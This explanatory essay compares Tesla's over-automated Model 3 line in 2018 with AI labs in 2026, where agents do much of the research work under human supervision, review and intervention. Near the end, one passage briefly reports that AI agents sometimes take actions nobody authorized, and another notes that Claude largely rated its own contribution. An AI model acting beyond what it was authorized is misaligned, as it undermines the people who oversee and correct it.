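Bad management cannot fully explain the retreat from automation, because Toyota pulled back too. It tried highly advanced automation at its Tahara plant in the 1980s, then put less emphasis on it at its next plant, in Kyushu. Nissan also seemed unlikely to carry out all its plans for automating assembly at its own new Kyushu plant. Western managers were trying to copy both companies' methods.

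Product variety works best as an explanation for Mercedes. It also fits Adidas, whose machines could not switch to other types of shoe when customers did. It is a poor explanation for GM, because American plants usually made only one or two models. Womack and colleagues even found that the plants with the most complicated mix of parts, colours and engines were the most productive. But those plants still did nearly all of their final assembly by hand, so the finding may show only that well-run factories can cope with variety, not that robots can.

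The case for a limit to automation itself is that Fiat, Volkswagen, GM and Toyota had different managers, products and labour relations, yet all cut back automation in final assembly, as Tesla did in 2018. One reason is that a stoppage there idles many people, whereas a stoppage in a body shop mostly idles other robots. Suppose 500 people work on an assembly line and a robot replaces one of them. If its faults stop the line for 1 per cent of the shift, the company loses the work of five people to save one. To save any labour, the robot must stop the line for less than 58 seconds in eight hours, even before counting the time of the technician who repairs it.

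This limit depends on how reliable the machines are, so it moves as they improve. It also explains how the other causes combine. Poor maintenance and frequent product changes both add stoppages, and final assembly can tolerate very few. Car makers are now testing the limit again. In June 2026, Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* quoted an Ars Technica report that GM had installed about 50 Fanuc robot arms at its Factory Zero in Detroit to help attach parts to cars on the assembly line. Factory Zero is the former Hamtramck plant, where GM once improved production by removing equipment.

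## What went wrong on Tesla's Model 3 line in 2018?

Tesla builds cars in Fremont, California, in the plant that GM and Toyota used to run as NUMMI. NUMMI had done well with modest automation, but Tesla tried to automate nearly everything for the Model 3, which was cheaper than its earlier cars. Two automated stages then held production back for about six months: a line in Nevada that packed battery cells into modules, and final assembly in Fremont. Tesla reached its target only after removing some machines, dropping some steps and adding an assembly line in a tent.

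Elon Musk, the chief executive, had wanted no people on the line because with them "you drop to people speed". According to MIT Technology Review's *Tesla’s Next Broken Promise*, the remaining workers would maintain and upgrade the machines and fix "anomalies". People did much the same work in the lights-out machine shops of the 1980s, but Musk planned to run final assembly this way, after other car makers had already retreated from automating it.

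### The climb to 5,000 cars a week

Tesla originally planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, according to DW. It delivered the first cars on 28 July 2017 and soon afterwards told shareholders that production was on track (Tesla, 2017). By the end of September it had made 260 cars and delivered 222 of them. Musk had promised 1,500, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production*. *Tesla Model 3 'Bottlenecks' Left Some Portions to Be Assembled by Hand* (Morris, 2017) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the automated line was incomplete and workers were assembling cars by hand until at least early September.

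In November Tesla (2017) moved its target date to late March 2018. By February Tesla (2018) was aiming for 2,500 cars a week by the end of March and 5,000 by the end of June. It missed the March target. In its best week before a planned stop in mid-April, it made 2,270 cars, according to Tesla (2018). Jenkins (2018) reported in *Tesla Model 3 Production Temporarily Suspended for a Second Time* that the stop was the second since late February and that employees said it would last four or five days.

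| Quarter | Model 3s made | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 260 | 20 |
| October–December 2017 | About 2,400 | About 190 |
| January–March 2018 | 9,766 | 750 |
| April–June 2018 | About 28,600 | 2,200 |
| July–September 2018 (Tesla's forecast) | 50,000–55,000 | 3,800–4,200 |

In the last week of June 2018, Tesla made 5,031 Model 3s, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan*. Musk slept at the factory for much of that week. Tesla could not yet sustain that pace of production. It made about 5,000 again in several weeks of July, but its forecast for the quarter works out at only about 4,000 a week.

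### Battery modules and fibreglass mats

Each Model 3 battery pack contains four modules, each made up of many small cells. At 5,000 cars a week, the Nevada factory had to finish a module about every 30 seconds, day and night. Module production had four zones, and the first two did not work. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Musk blamed a subcontractor responsible for making the equipment in the second zone work together, and said Tesla had only recently learned how bad the problem was. Tesla's engineers rewrote all of that zone's software in four weeks. Making and installing the new mechanical and electrical parts took much longer.

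Tesla's older Model S and Model X lines were much less automated, so managers could add workers when a machine failed. The Model 3's battery module line was so tightly integrated that people could not easily do a broken machine's work. Musk compared it to having to work out a few spreadsheet cells by hand. Workers did pack battery cells by hand for a time, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, but Musk called this kind of bypass "really inefficient".

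Tesla had its German automation subsidiary, Grohmann, build a new module line that it expected to match the three existing lines combined. But by May 2018, before installing the new line, Tesla had largely cleared the bottleneck by adding several semi-automated lines and improving the original ones. More people and better robots both helped. The fully automated fourth zone was by then producing enough for 3,000 cars a week.

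Another robot used cameras to find fibreglass mats, pick them up and bond them to the top of the finished packs. In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), held on 2 May, Musk called the mats "basically fluff". The robot often missed the mat or put it in a random place, and the line kept stopping. Highly paid maintenance engineers had to look after the robot around the clock, which Musk said cost far more than having workers place the mats. Tesla then tested a car with and without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise, and removed them from the design.

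Musk told analysts that Tesla had cut the time to make a pack from seven hours to under 70 minutes in three weeks. Only part of that improvement came from the mats, because Tesla was simplifying other things too. For example, every pack had a hole for a front motor, which Tesla was covering with a plate on cars with only a rear motor.

### Conveyors, seats and cameras

In final assembly, the worst problem was bringing parts to the cars. Tesla had built a network of conveyors with about 500 machines to lift parts, and in February 2018 Musk called it "probably the most sophisticated in the world". Fortune's *‘Words Fail Me. It’s Insanity.’* (2018) reports that by spring the company had removed the network and workers were delivering the parts instead. Tesla (2018) later told shareholders that the lifters had been out of action too often and that the high density of the line had made the problem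 harder to solve.

This would have been hard because the stations were in series, so a fault at one could stop the whole line. If each of 500 lifters ran for an average of 1,000 hours between faults, one would fail about every two hours. If every fault stopped the line for 20 minutes, the line would lose about a seventh of its time. Buffers between stations could reduce that loss, but a dense line has little room for them.

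Former employees told CNBC about a related project, a software-controlled conveyor called the "magic carpet" that was meant to bring parts to workers. Tesla planned to spend $40 million on it and had 20 engineers work on it for three months, but it never worked, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk is too ambitious for Tesla’s own good*. It may have been part of the network that Tesla tore out and replaced with workers using carts.

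The same employees described a camera system for inspecting finished cars. It took high-resolution photographs and sent them to inspectors elsewhere in the factory, who approved the car or flagged a fault. People would therefore still have judged every car even if the system had worked perfectly. But the cameras could not always get a clear view of important parts, and they got in the workers' way. In August Tesla described only "a thorough set of measurements and tests" for each finished car, so it is unclear how much of the inspection went back to people on the line.

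Robots also struggled with door seals. Musk's team had warned that robots were badly suited to fitting them, and Tesla stopped using the robots that summer. Seals and fibreglass mats are both hard for robots to handle because they bend when gripped.

In its May letter, Tesla listed seat installation among the steps it had automated to spare workers awkward movements, and called its automation of general assembly (its name for final assembly) very successful. But AIwire (2018), summarizing a New York Times report from around the start of July, describes major problems getting robots to bolt seats to the car. Tesla was reportedly hiring 400 workers a week for this and similar tasks. Managers also reprogrammed the welding robots to make fewer welds, which shortened the work without adding workers.

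### A line in a tent

According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains why Tesla built a tent* (2018), Musk said Tesla needed another general assembly line to reach 5,000 cars a week and had no time to put up a building. In mid-June he announced that the company had built the line in three weeks, partly from spare pieces of the removed conveyor system. The line stood in a 137,250-square-foot tent beside the factory. An analyst who had met Tesla's investor relations staff expected it to start out fully manual and be automated in steps.

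Max Warburton, a Bernstein analyst who had once compared car plants for a living, thought Tesla had built the tent because there was no space beside the failed robots for people to do the work. He said the quality would be "shocking". James Womack, co-author of the MIT study of car plants, predicted that Musk would need a second tent for repairs.

In August Tesla reported that the tent line roughly matched the main line in quality and cost. Although these were the company's own assessments, they reflected poorly on its automation, because a line built in three weeks was doing as well as one that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the main line had not yet reached 5,000 cars a week and its equipment costs were spread over fewer cars than planned.

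Tesla credited the quick construction to the car's simple design. General assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70 per cent fewer than on a conventional line, and every Model 3 used the same body frame, while the Model S had more than 80 versions. Like IBM with its Proprinter, Tesla had designed a product for robots and found that people could also build it easily.

Tesla still needed a great deal of labour to build its cars. Michelle Hill, a manufacturing expert at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, told Bloomberg Businessweek that a typical Toyota plant needed about 30 hours of labour per car and that Tesla needed more than three times as many. Tesla's Fremont plant had about 10,000 workers, and in the last week of June it made cars at a rate of 350,000 a year, or 35 per worker. In 2006, GM and Toyota had made more than 400,000 cars there with less than half as many workers, or over 80 per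 worker. Tesla made more of its own parts, so the true gap was smaller.

Two former employees said the rush had also made maintenance lax. Paint once built up on a conveyor until the conveyor dropped a Model S body into a tank, and the recovery took eight hours, according to The Truth About Cars (2018). Tesla had added machines that needed more care while pressing its staff to keep the line moving.

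### How much of the delay did automation cause?

"Excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake," Musk tweeted in April 2018, adding that the mistake was his, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. But he gave CBS a broader explanation that month, saying that Tesla had put too much new technology into the car at once and should have introduced it in stages, according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Model 3 robotic ’production hell’ highlights danger of automating too quickly*.

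The launch was rushed. One supplier told Bloomberg Businessweek that Tesla had first expected to reach large-scale production in 28 months, then cut 15 months from the schedule after customers ordered far more cars than it had expected. Tesla also had the engineers who designed the car invent its production process. Hill said Toyota would never try out a new manufacturing system and a new workforce on a car nobody had built before.

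Tesla has not published a breakdown of the delay by cause, but the order of the bottlenecks gives a rough idea. The module line was the main constraint from autumn 2017 until spring 2018. In May, Musk named general assembly as the biggest remaining risk, followed by the paint shop. So most of the six-month delay arose on automated lines.

Tesla might still have been late with fewer robots. The line was unfinished in the summer of 2017, and a subcontractor's poor work went unnoticed. Both were failures of planning and supervision. Heavy automation also worked well in some places. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Tesla's Model 3 Factory* reports that the body line was 95 per cent automated, and in early May Musk said the body shop could already handle more than 3,000 cars a week. Car makers had been welding bodies with robots for decades, so Tesla was automating a process that the industry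 understood.

Most likely, the rush caused many of the faults, and automation made them last longer because workers could not take over the machines' work. The case against automation is strongest in final assembly. Tesla built a workable manual line there in three weeks in 2018, so it could presumably have built one in 2017 and added robots later.

### The Bernstein calculation

Warburton and a Bernstein colleague, A. M. Sacconaghi, thought automating final assembly would lose money even if it worked. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* quotes their calculation, which they published before Musk's admission. They assumed that final assembly takes 10 hours of labour per car and that a normal plant automates less than 5 per cent of the tasks. If Tesla automated half the tasks, it would save about five hours, worth $150 at $30 an hour. But it would also need an engineer to program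 and maintain the robots, at about $100 an hour, leaving a saving of only $50 per car.

Against that, they estimated that Tesla had spent $4,000 more than a normal plant for each car of annual capacity. Spread over seven years of production, this adds about $570 to the cost of every car:

$150 labour saved − $100 for the engineer − $570 extra equipment cost = a loss of about $520 per car

To break even, the extra equipment would have to cost less than $350 per car of annual capacity. Even if the robots needed no engineers, the limit would be only $1,050, about a quarter of Bernstein's estimate.

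These inputs are guesses, and the calculation assigns the whole $4,000 to final assembly, though Tesla had also invested heavily elsewhere. Deepak Ahuja, Tesla's finance chief, disputed the comparison with other companies. He told analysts that equipment would cost well under $2,000 per car at full production, less than at most competitors. Bernstein estimated that Tesla had spent about twice as much as a normal car maker. That implies roughly $8,000 per car of annual capacity, or $1,140 per car built over seven years, which fits Ahuja's figure, so the two sides disagreed mainly about what rivals spent.

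Tesla's accounts suggest Bernstein may have underestimated the possible savings, but not by enough to change the conclusion much. The company put general assembly at about 3 per cent of the Model 3's cost, excluding components. If a car cost $45,000 to make, assembly would account for $1,350. Halving that would save $675, only about $100 more than Bernstein's estimate of the extra equipment cost.

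Warburton's claim about quality is weaker. He wrote that automation was "statistically inversely correlated to quality", but MacDuffie and Pil had found that the more automated plants had fewer defects by 1993–94. He made a stronger point with a rule from lean production, that a company should stabilize a process before automating it because otherwise "you get automated errors".

Bernstein's calculation also leaves out speed, which was Musk's main reason for wanting robots. Doubling the speed of a line can save a company from building a second factory, which could be worth far more than $150 of labour per car. Tesla had not achieved this in 2018. On the May call, Brian Johnson of Barclays worked out that 5,000 cars a week meant one every two minutes, while the best plants took 50 seconds to a minute. Tesla's managers replied that the line moved faster than that when it was running and that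 the average included stoppages, though stoppages also delay deliveries to buyers.

### What Tesla automated later

Tesla never gave up on automating the Model 3. In May 2018 it called the return to manual work temporary, and Ahuja expected the company to cut much of the extra labour once production was stable. Tesla had already automated the difficult job of assembling front seats at its seat factory near Fremont, where more than a dozen robots put together the motors, hinges, heaters and frames. It claimed this was the world's first front-seat line with no people on it. Other car makers usually leave this labour-intensive work to suppliers.

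Tesla removed other work through redesign. Musk admitted on the May call that Tesla could have made the Model 3 much easier to produce, and promised that its next car, the Model Y, would be. When Tesla began making the Model Y in 2020, it replaced about 70 pieces of the rear underbody with large aluminium castings. A casting machine can form a section in one operation that robots would otherwise weld together from stamped parts. Since robots already did nearly all the welding, the castings mainly reduced the number of robots and the floor space Tesla needed. With fewer machines to maintain, a plant can need less human work after a redesign even if its percentage of automated steps stays the same.

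Tesla recovered financially, and its *Q3 2020 Update* (2020) reports more than $1.9 billion of free cash flow over four quarters. Business Insider later found that the company seemed to have struck a better balance between people and robots, but ten current and former workers said many kinds of machines at Fremont still failed frequently.

Tesla's plants were still far from lights-out at the start of 2025. According to its annual reports, the company had about 49,000 employees at the end of 2018 and about 126,000 at the end of 2024. Annual production rose from about 255,000 vehicles to 1.77 million over the same period, so output per employee nearly tripled, from 5 vehicles to 14. Much of that gain probably came from running larger factories closer to capacity. The employee counts also include sales staff, engineers and the energy business, so they are a crude measure of automation, but they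 show that Tesla needed many more people as it grew.

Tesla designed what it calls an "unboxed" process for the Cybercab, a driverless taxi it planned to start building in Texas in 2026. The factory builds large sections of the car separately and joins them near the end, instead of moving a complete body down the line and fitting parts through its door openings. This gives robots and people more room to work than they had on the dense Model 3 line. Musk has talked of making a car every ten seconds or less, a goal about as ambitious as the 2016 plans. Tesla would have to sustain that rate to show it had met the goal.

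### Musk's rule that automation comes last

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a general rule that Musk later drew from the Model 3. Engineers should first question every requirement, then delete any part or step they can, simplify what is left, speed it up, and only then automate it. Musk told Isaacson that the big mistake in Nevada and Fremont was starting by automating every step.

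The fibreglass mats are the best example. Tesla built a complicated robot to place them, then paid engineers to keep it running, and only later asked whether the car needed them. A noise test at the start would have avoided that work. No improvement to the robot could have shown whether the mats were needed, because its job was only to place them, and someone outside that job had to ask what they were for.

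The rule explains less about the module line. An electric car needs its cells, so Tesla could not delete the work of packing them. It could have simplified the process and built the first modules by hand while it tested the machines, but at 5,000 cars a week it would probably have needed a lot of automation anyway. The failure had more to do with Tesla accepting a subcontractor's system before checking that it worked.

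If engineers take the rule too literally, they may also design a product that robots cannot build. When Fanuc redesigned its motors and Volkswagen its Golf, both companies planned for automatic assembly from the start. Musk said on the May 2018 call that decisions early in a car's development have "massive implications" for later spending on equipment. A company can follow the rule and still avoid this problem by designing the car for robots from the start and buying the robots only after people have built enough cars by hand to find out which steps are unnecessary.

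## What do people still do in AI labs where agents do most of the work?

Tesla automated its Model 3 line before people had learned to build the car by hand, whereas researchers at the leading AI companies already knew how to do their whole job before they handed more and more of its tasks to agents during 2026. By the autumn, agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were running for several times as many hours as the research staff worked. Its rival Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work of building new models. Neither company has a lab that runs without people, and their figures give a rough idea of what those people do.

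### The jobs in an AI lab

A staffing report needs a list of jobs. The research group Epoch AI drew one up for AI R&D in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. The database is too coarse to show what happens inside an AI lab, so Epoch listed more than sixty tasks of its own and sorted them into six phases. Each phase has a rough counterpart in a factory:

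| Phase | Work it covers | Who does similar work in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Managers |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Product and process engineers |
| Build | Code and datasets | Programmers and toolmakers |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Operators and maintenance technicians |
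| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments and outside work | Inspectors and quality engineers |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Supervisors and planners |

Nearly all of this work would count as indirect labour in a factory. The equivalent of direct labour is training the model, which computers have always done. An AI lab therefore resembles Seiko's watch plant, whose workers were all engineers, but agents are taking over the indirect labour that factories left to people.

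Epoch also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and fits the parts together. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Only level 5 ("autonomous") needs little or no human involvement.

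Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. The list also describes research as people do it now, and some tasks may disappear without anyone automating them, as the fitting of Tesla's fibreglass mats did. Epoch gives the example of a memo summarizing results, which AI systems may not need if they can share findings in other ways.

### Agent hours and human hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, compares the hours agents run with the hours people work. Before June, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI raised the figure to 5.7 in a second *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November.

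eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time, including the time of subagents, which other agents start. At the same eight hours per workday, 5.7 workdays are 45.6 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each person at work. Agents then account for 85 per cent of combined human and agent hours.

That does not mean the agents do 85 per cent of the work. The machining cell described earlier cuts for 12 hours after an hour and a half of loading, so it scores 8 on this measure, higher than OpenAI's lab, but it does not do eight days' work for each day its operator puts in. An hour of agent time might produce more than a researcher would in a day, or it might produce code that somebody throws away.

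AI use also varies widely between researchers, which the averages don't show. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so some of those who use less AI may have jobs with less to delegate.

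OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch's categories to see what the agents were used for. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

This last result is good evidence that researchers do not have agents write many plans. It is weaker evidence about who influences the plans, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, which are small chunks of text. A program can take thousands of tokens, while a recommendation to drop a project takes a few dozen. If an agent analyses ten experiments and recommends one, and the researcher agrees, nearly all the tokens count as analysis.

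The researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with the use of its coding agent, Codex, but that its computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

### How far agents get before someone steps in

An intervention is a person's correction or redirection of an agent during a task. The share of tasks that agents finish without one is the closest thing in these reports to a factory's unattended run. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them:

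| Time a person would need | Finished without intervention, March 2026 | Finished without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The formula for factory lines helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose a typical task takes three hours in the first group and six in the second, and that agents get into trouble at a constant rate. If 46 per cent of three-hour tasks need no help, then 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 per cent, of six-hour tasks should need none, but the actual figure was 35 per cent. For March, the formula predicts 5 per cent, but the actual figure was 13 per cent. Trouble is therefore spread unevenly. Some tasks may suit agents from start to finish while others go wrong early, or researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks easy.

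In both rows, the amount of work an agent gets through before it needs help roughly doubled in seven months, but it is still small compared with a research project. At the rate the longer tasks imply, an agent would finish a 40-hour task without help about once in a thousand attempts. The formula underestimated success on six-hour tasks, so it may do the same here, but a project that takes a team several months contains many 40-hour weeks of work.

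People still help with many of the tasks that agents complete. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If exactly half of the successes needed no help, an agent that completed 35 per cent of tasks unaided would have an overall success rate of 70 per cent. These figures do not show how much human time the help took. An intervention could be a sentence typed in ten seconds or an afternoon spent finding out why the agent was taking the wrong approach.

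Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the 46 per cent as a share of delegated tasks, so the figure leaves out any task that a researcher thought an agent would spoil. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would finish 23 per cent of all such tasks alone.

Over time, though, researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate can hide progress. Suppose they delegate the easiest 20 of their 100 tasks in March, and agents finish 10. In October they delegate 60, many of them harder, and agents finish 27. The success rate has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent, although agents now complete almost three times as many tasks. OpenAI says its researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, so its agents may have improved faster than the table suggests.

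OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, and its September report left out tasks where the classifier was uncertain. The results are probably more informative about engineering than about open-ended research, because tests can check whether a program works, but it may take months to learn whether an idea for a new training method was a good one.

Agents' success depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model when people use it. A likely reason is that inference code must be both correct and very fast on particular hardware, while problems in a training run often show up in a chart. People are bad at monitoring, as the vigilance experiments showed. A 79 per cent success rate is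 still low for overnight monitoring, and the harm from the failures depends on whether they are false alarms or missed faults.

Agents look more capable on benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The comparison with OpenAI is loose because its researchers use different models, and benchmark tasks are also tidier than lab work. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small model with coordinating five projects that span a million lines of code and have no clear test of success.

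### Support staff, reviewers and waiting agents

Agents have taken over some of the support that OpenAI's researchers used to get from each other. The company found that the number of new daily posts had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as it knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance dropped during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems.

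This is a clear case of indirect labour moving from repair to redesign. But the number of posts does not show how much expert time the channel still takes, because agents may be handling the easy questions and leaving the hardest ones. Support teams may also hear less about what keeps breaking, much as maintenance managers did once machinists no longer ran the machines.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. For example, suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, with 70 spent writing code and running experiments and 30 spent choosing, checking and discussing. If agents remove nine-tenths of the coding and experiment work, the project needs 37 hours of human work. Choosing, checking and discussing still take 30 hours, but their share of the researchers' time rises from 30 to 81 per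 cent.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code at Anthropic that human review became the constraint. The company could review less or have Claude review its own work, but either choice would mean accepting more code that no person had read.

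Waiting for people also slows agents' work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 study of employment that agent sessions were idle about 80 per cent of the time for this reason. At that rate, a ten-hour session would contain two hours of work by the agent and eight hours of waiting. Making the agent ten times faster would shorten the session to 8.2 hours, while getting replies twice as quickly would shorten it to six.

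An idle machine tool wastes expensive equipment, but an idle session uses hardly any computing power. A researcher can open five sessions and answer them in turn, as a machinist minds several lathes. So although the 80 per cent figure shows that people set the pace of a typical session, the lab as a whole would not necessarily go five times faster without them.

### Anthropic's 26 per cent

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies measure how much of AI R&D the AI itself performs, how well people oversee what agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Journalists mostly focused on the first measure, as Campbell (2026) did in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share of work Claude "leads" had been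 under 1 per cent in February. No part of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic rated how much of each part of the work Claude does. Epoch's scale also uses "leads", as the name of level 4. If Anthropic means the same thing by it, people still supervise, correct and approve the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads, and they do a larger share of the other 74 per cent. The work Claude leads resembles a machine shop running at night, where the person who set up the job during the day is on call.

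The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent looks so large partly because "leads" is a threshold. Suppose Claude did somewhat less than half of the work on 26 of 100 tasks in February and somewhat more than half in September. The index would rise from 0 to 26 per cent, although the human work on those tasks had fallen only modestly. Agents could also halve the time people spend on a task without leading it, and the index would not change.

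Any such index of automation also depends on how tasks are weighted. If they are weighted by the hours people used to spend on them, decisions count for very little, because choosing the next big training run might take a few meetings while writing the code takes months. Decisions might dominate the index if tasks were weighted by their effect on the finished model instead. A lab could therefore report a high percentage of automated work while people still made all the most important decisions.

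A more awkward problem is that Claude did most of the rating. A model judging its own contribution may lack evidence that a researcher later had to redo the work. If it applies the wrong definition of "leads", it will repeat the error across thousands of ratings, and a larger sample will not correct it. The best check would be for people to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's scores.

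Human ratings also have problems. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

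### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to them or to the company's internal systems.

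METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that AP (2026) left out when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

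The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

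METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It makes the very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That effect is large, but much smaller than one might expect from agents that run for several times as many hours as people work. The rest of the process limits what a lab gets out of those agent hours.

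Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe the important redactions. But it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what that evidence showed.

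In a public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it left readers with a lower figure in mind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

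METR's result is about speed, and a lab can speed up without employing fewer people. Its 80 per cent guess suggests that hiring was not the main cause of the acceleration, but does not show which jobs the staff could have skipped.

### The work left to people

In late 2026, people at OpenAI or Anthropic were still doing at least these jobs:

- setting research priorities, on which OpenAI's agents spend very little of their output;
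- judging which ideas and results to pursue, a skill that researchers have also begun to test in models;
- turning a broad aim into a well-defined task, and deciding whether to give it to an agent;
- correcting agents partway through, especially on tasks that would take a person half a day or more;
- writing or repairing code that agents usually get wrong, such as inference code;
- reviewing agents' code, which at Anthropic became the slowest step;
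- answering agents that have stopped to wait for a reply;
- dealing with the faults in training runs that monitoring agents miss or misread;
- improving the research systems that agents and researchers share;
- deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a model, as OpenAI's leaders did when they paused some training in the summer.

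## Would a fully automated AI lab still need people for repairs and faults?

An AI lab has to deal with three kinds of faults. Chips, cooling and power supplies fail, as machines do in any plant. Faulty software crashes training runs and breaks data pipelines. AI agents also sometimes take actions that nobody authorized, a problem that machine tools such as lathes don't have. Software repair is probably the closest to needing no people, and correcting the agents' unauthorized actions is the furthest from it.

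### Chips, cooling and power

The best public record of faults in a large training run dates from 2024, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job, like a fault on a line of stations in series. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. It had planned 47 of those stops, for example to update firmware. The other 419 had these causes:

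| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU's main memory | 72 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of host machines | 32 |
| Other host parts, such as disks and power supplies | 21 |
| Unknown | 7 |

The job therefore stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, although the chips' combined running time was nearly six years per stop. The run still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, so the average stop lost at most 17 minutes. Only three stops needed significant manual work, a self-recovery share of about 99.3 per cent. This leaves out small interventions, which Meta did not count. If a person is needed once every 18 days on average, the formula for factory lines gives the run a 98 per cent chance of getting through an eight-hour night without one and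 a 19 per cent chance of getting through 30 days.

Training jobs that use more chips stop more often, but not always in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta and 2.7 hours for the larger Llama 3 job. If the chips had been equally reliable, the Llama 3 job would have failed every half hour. Either its hardware was better or Meta counted failures differently.

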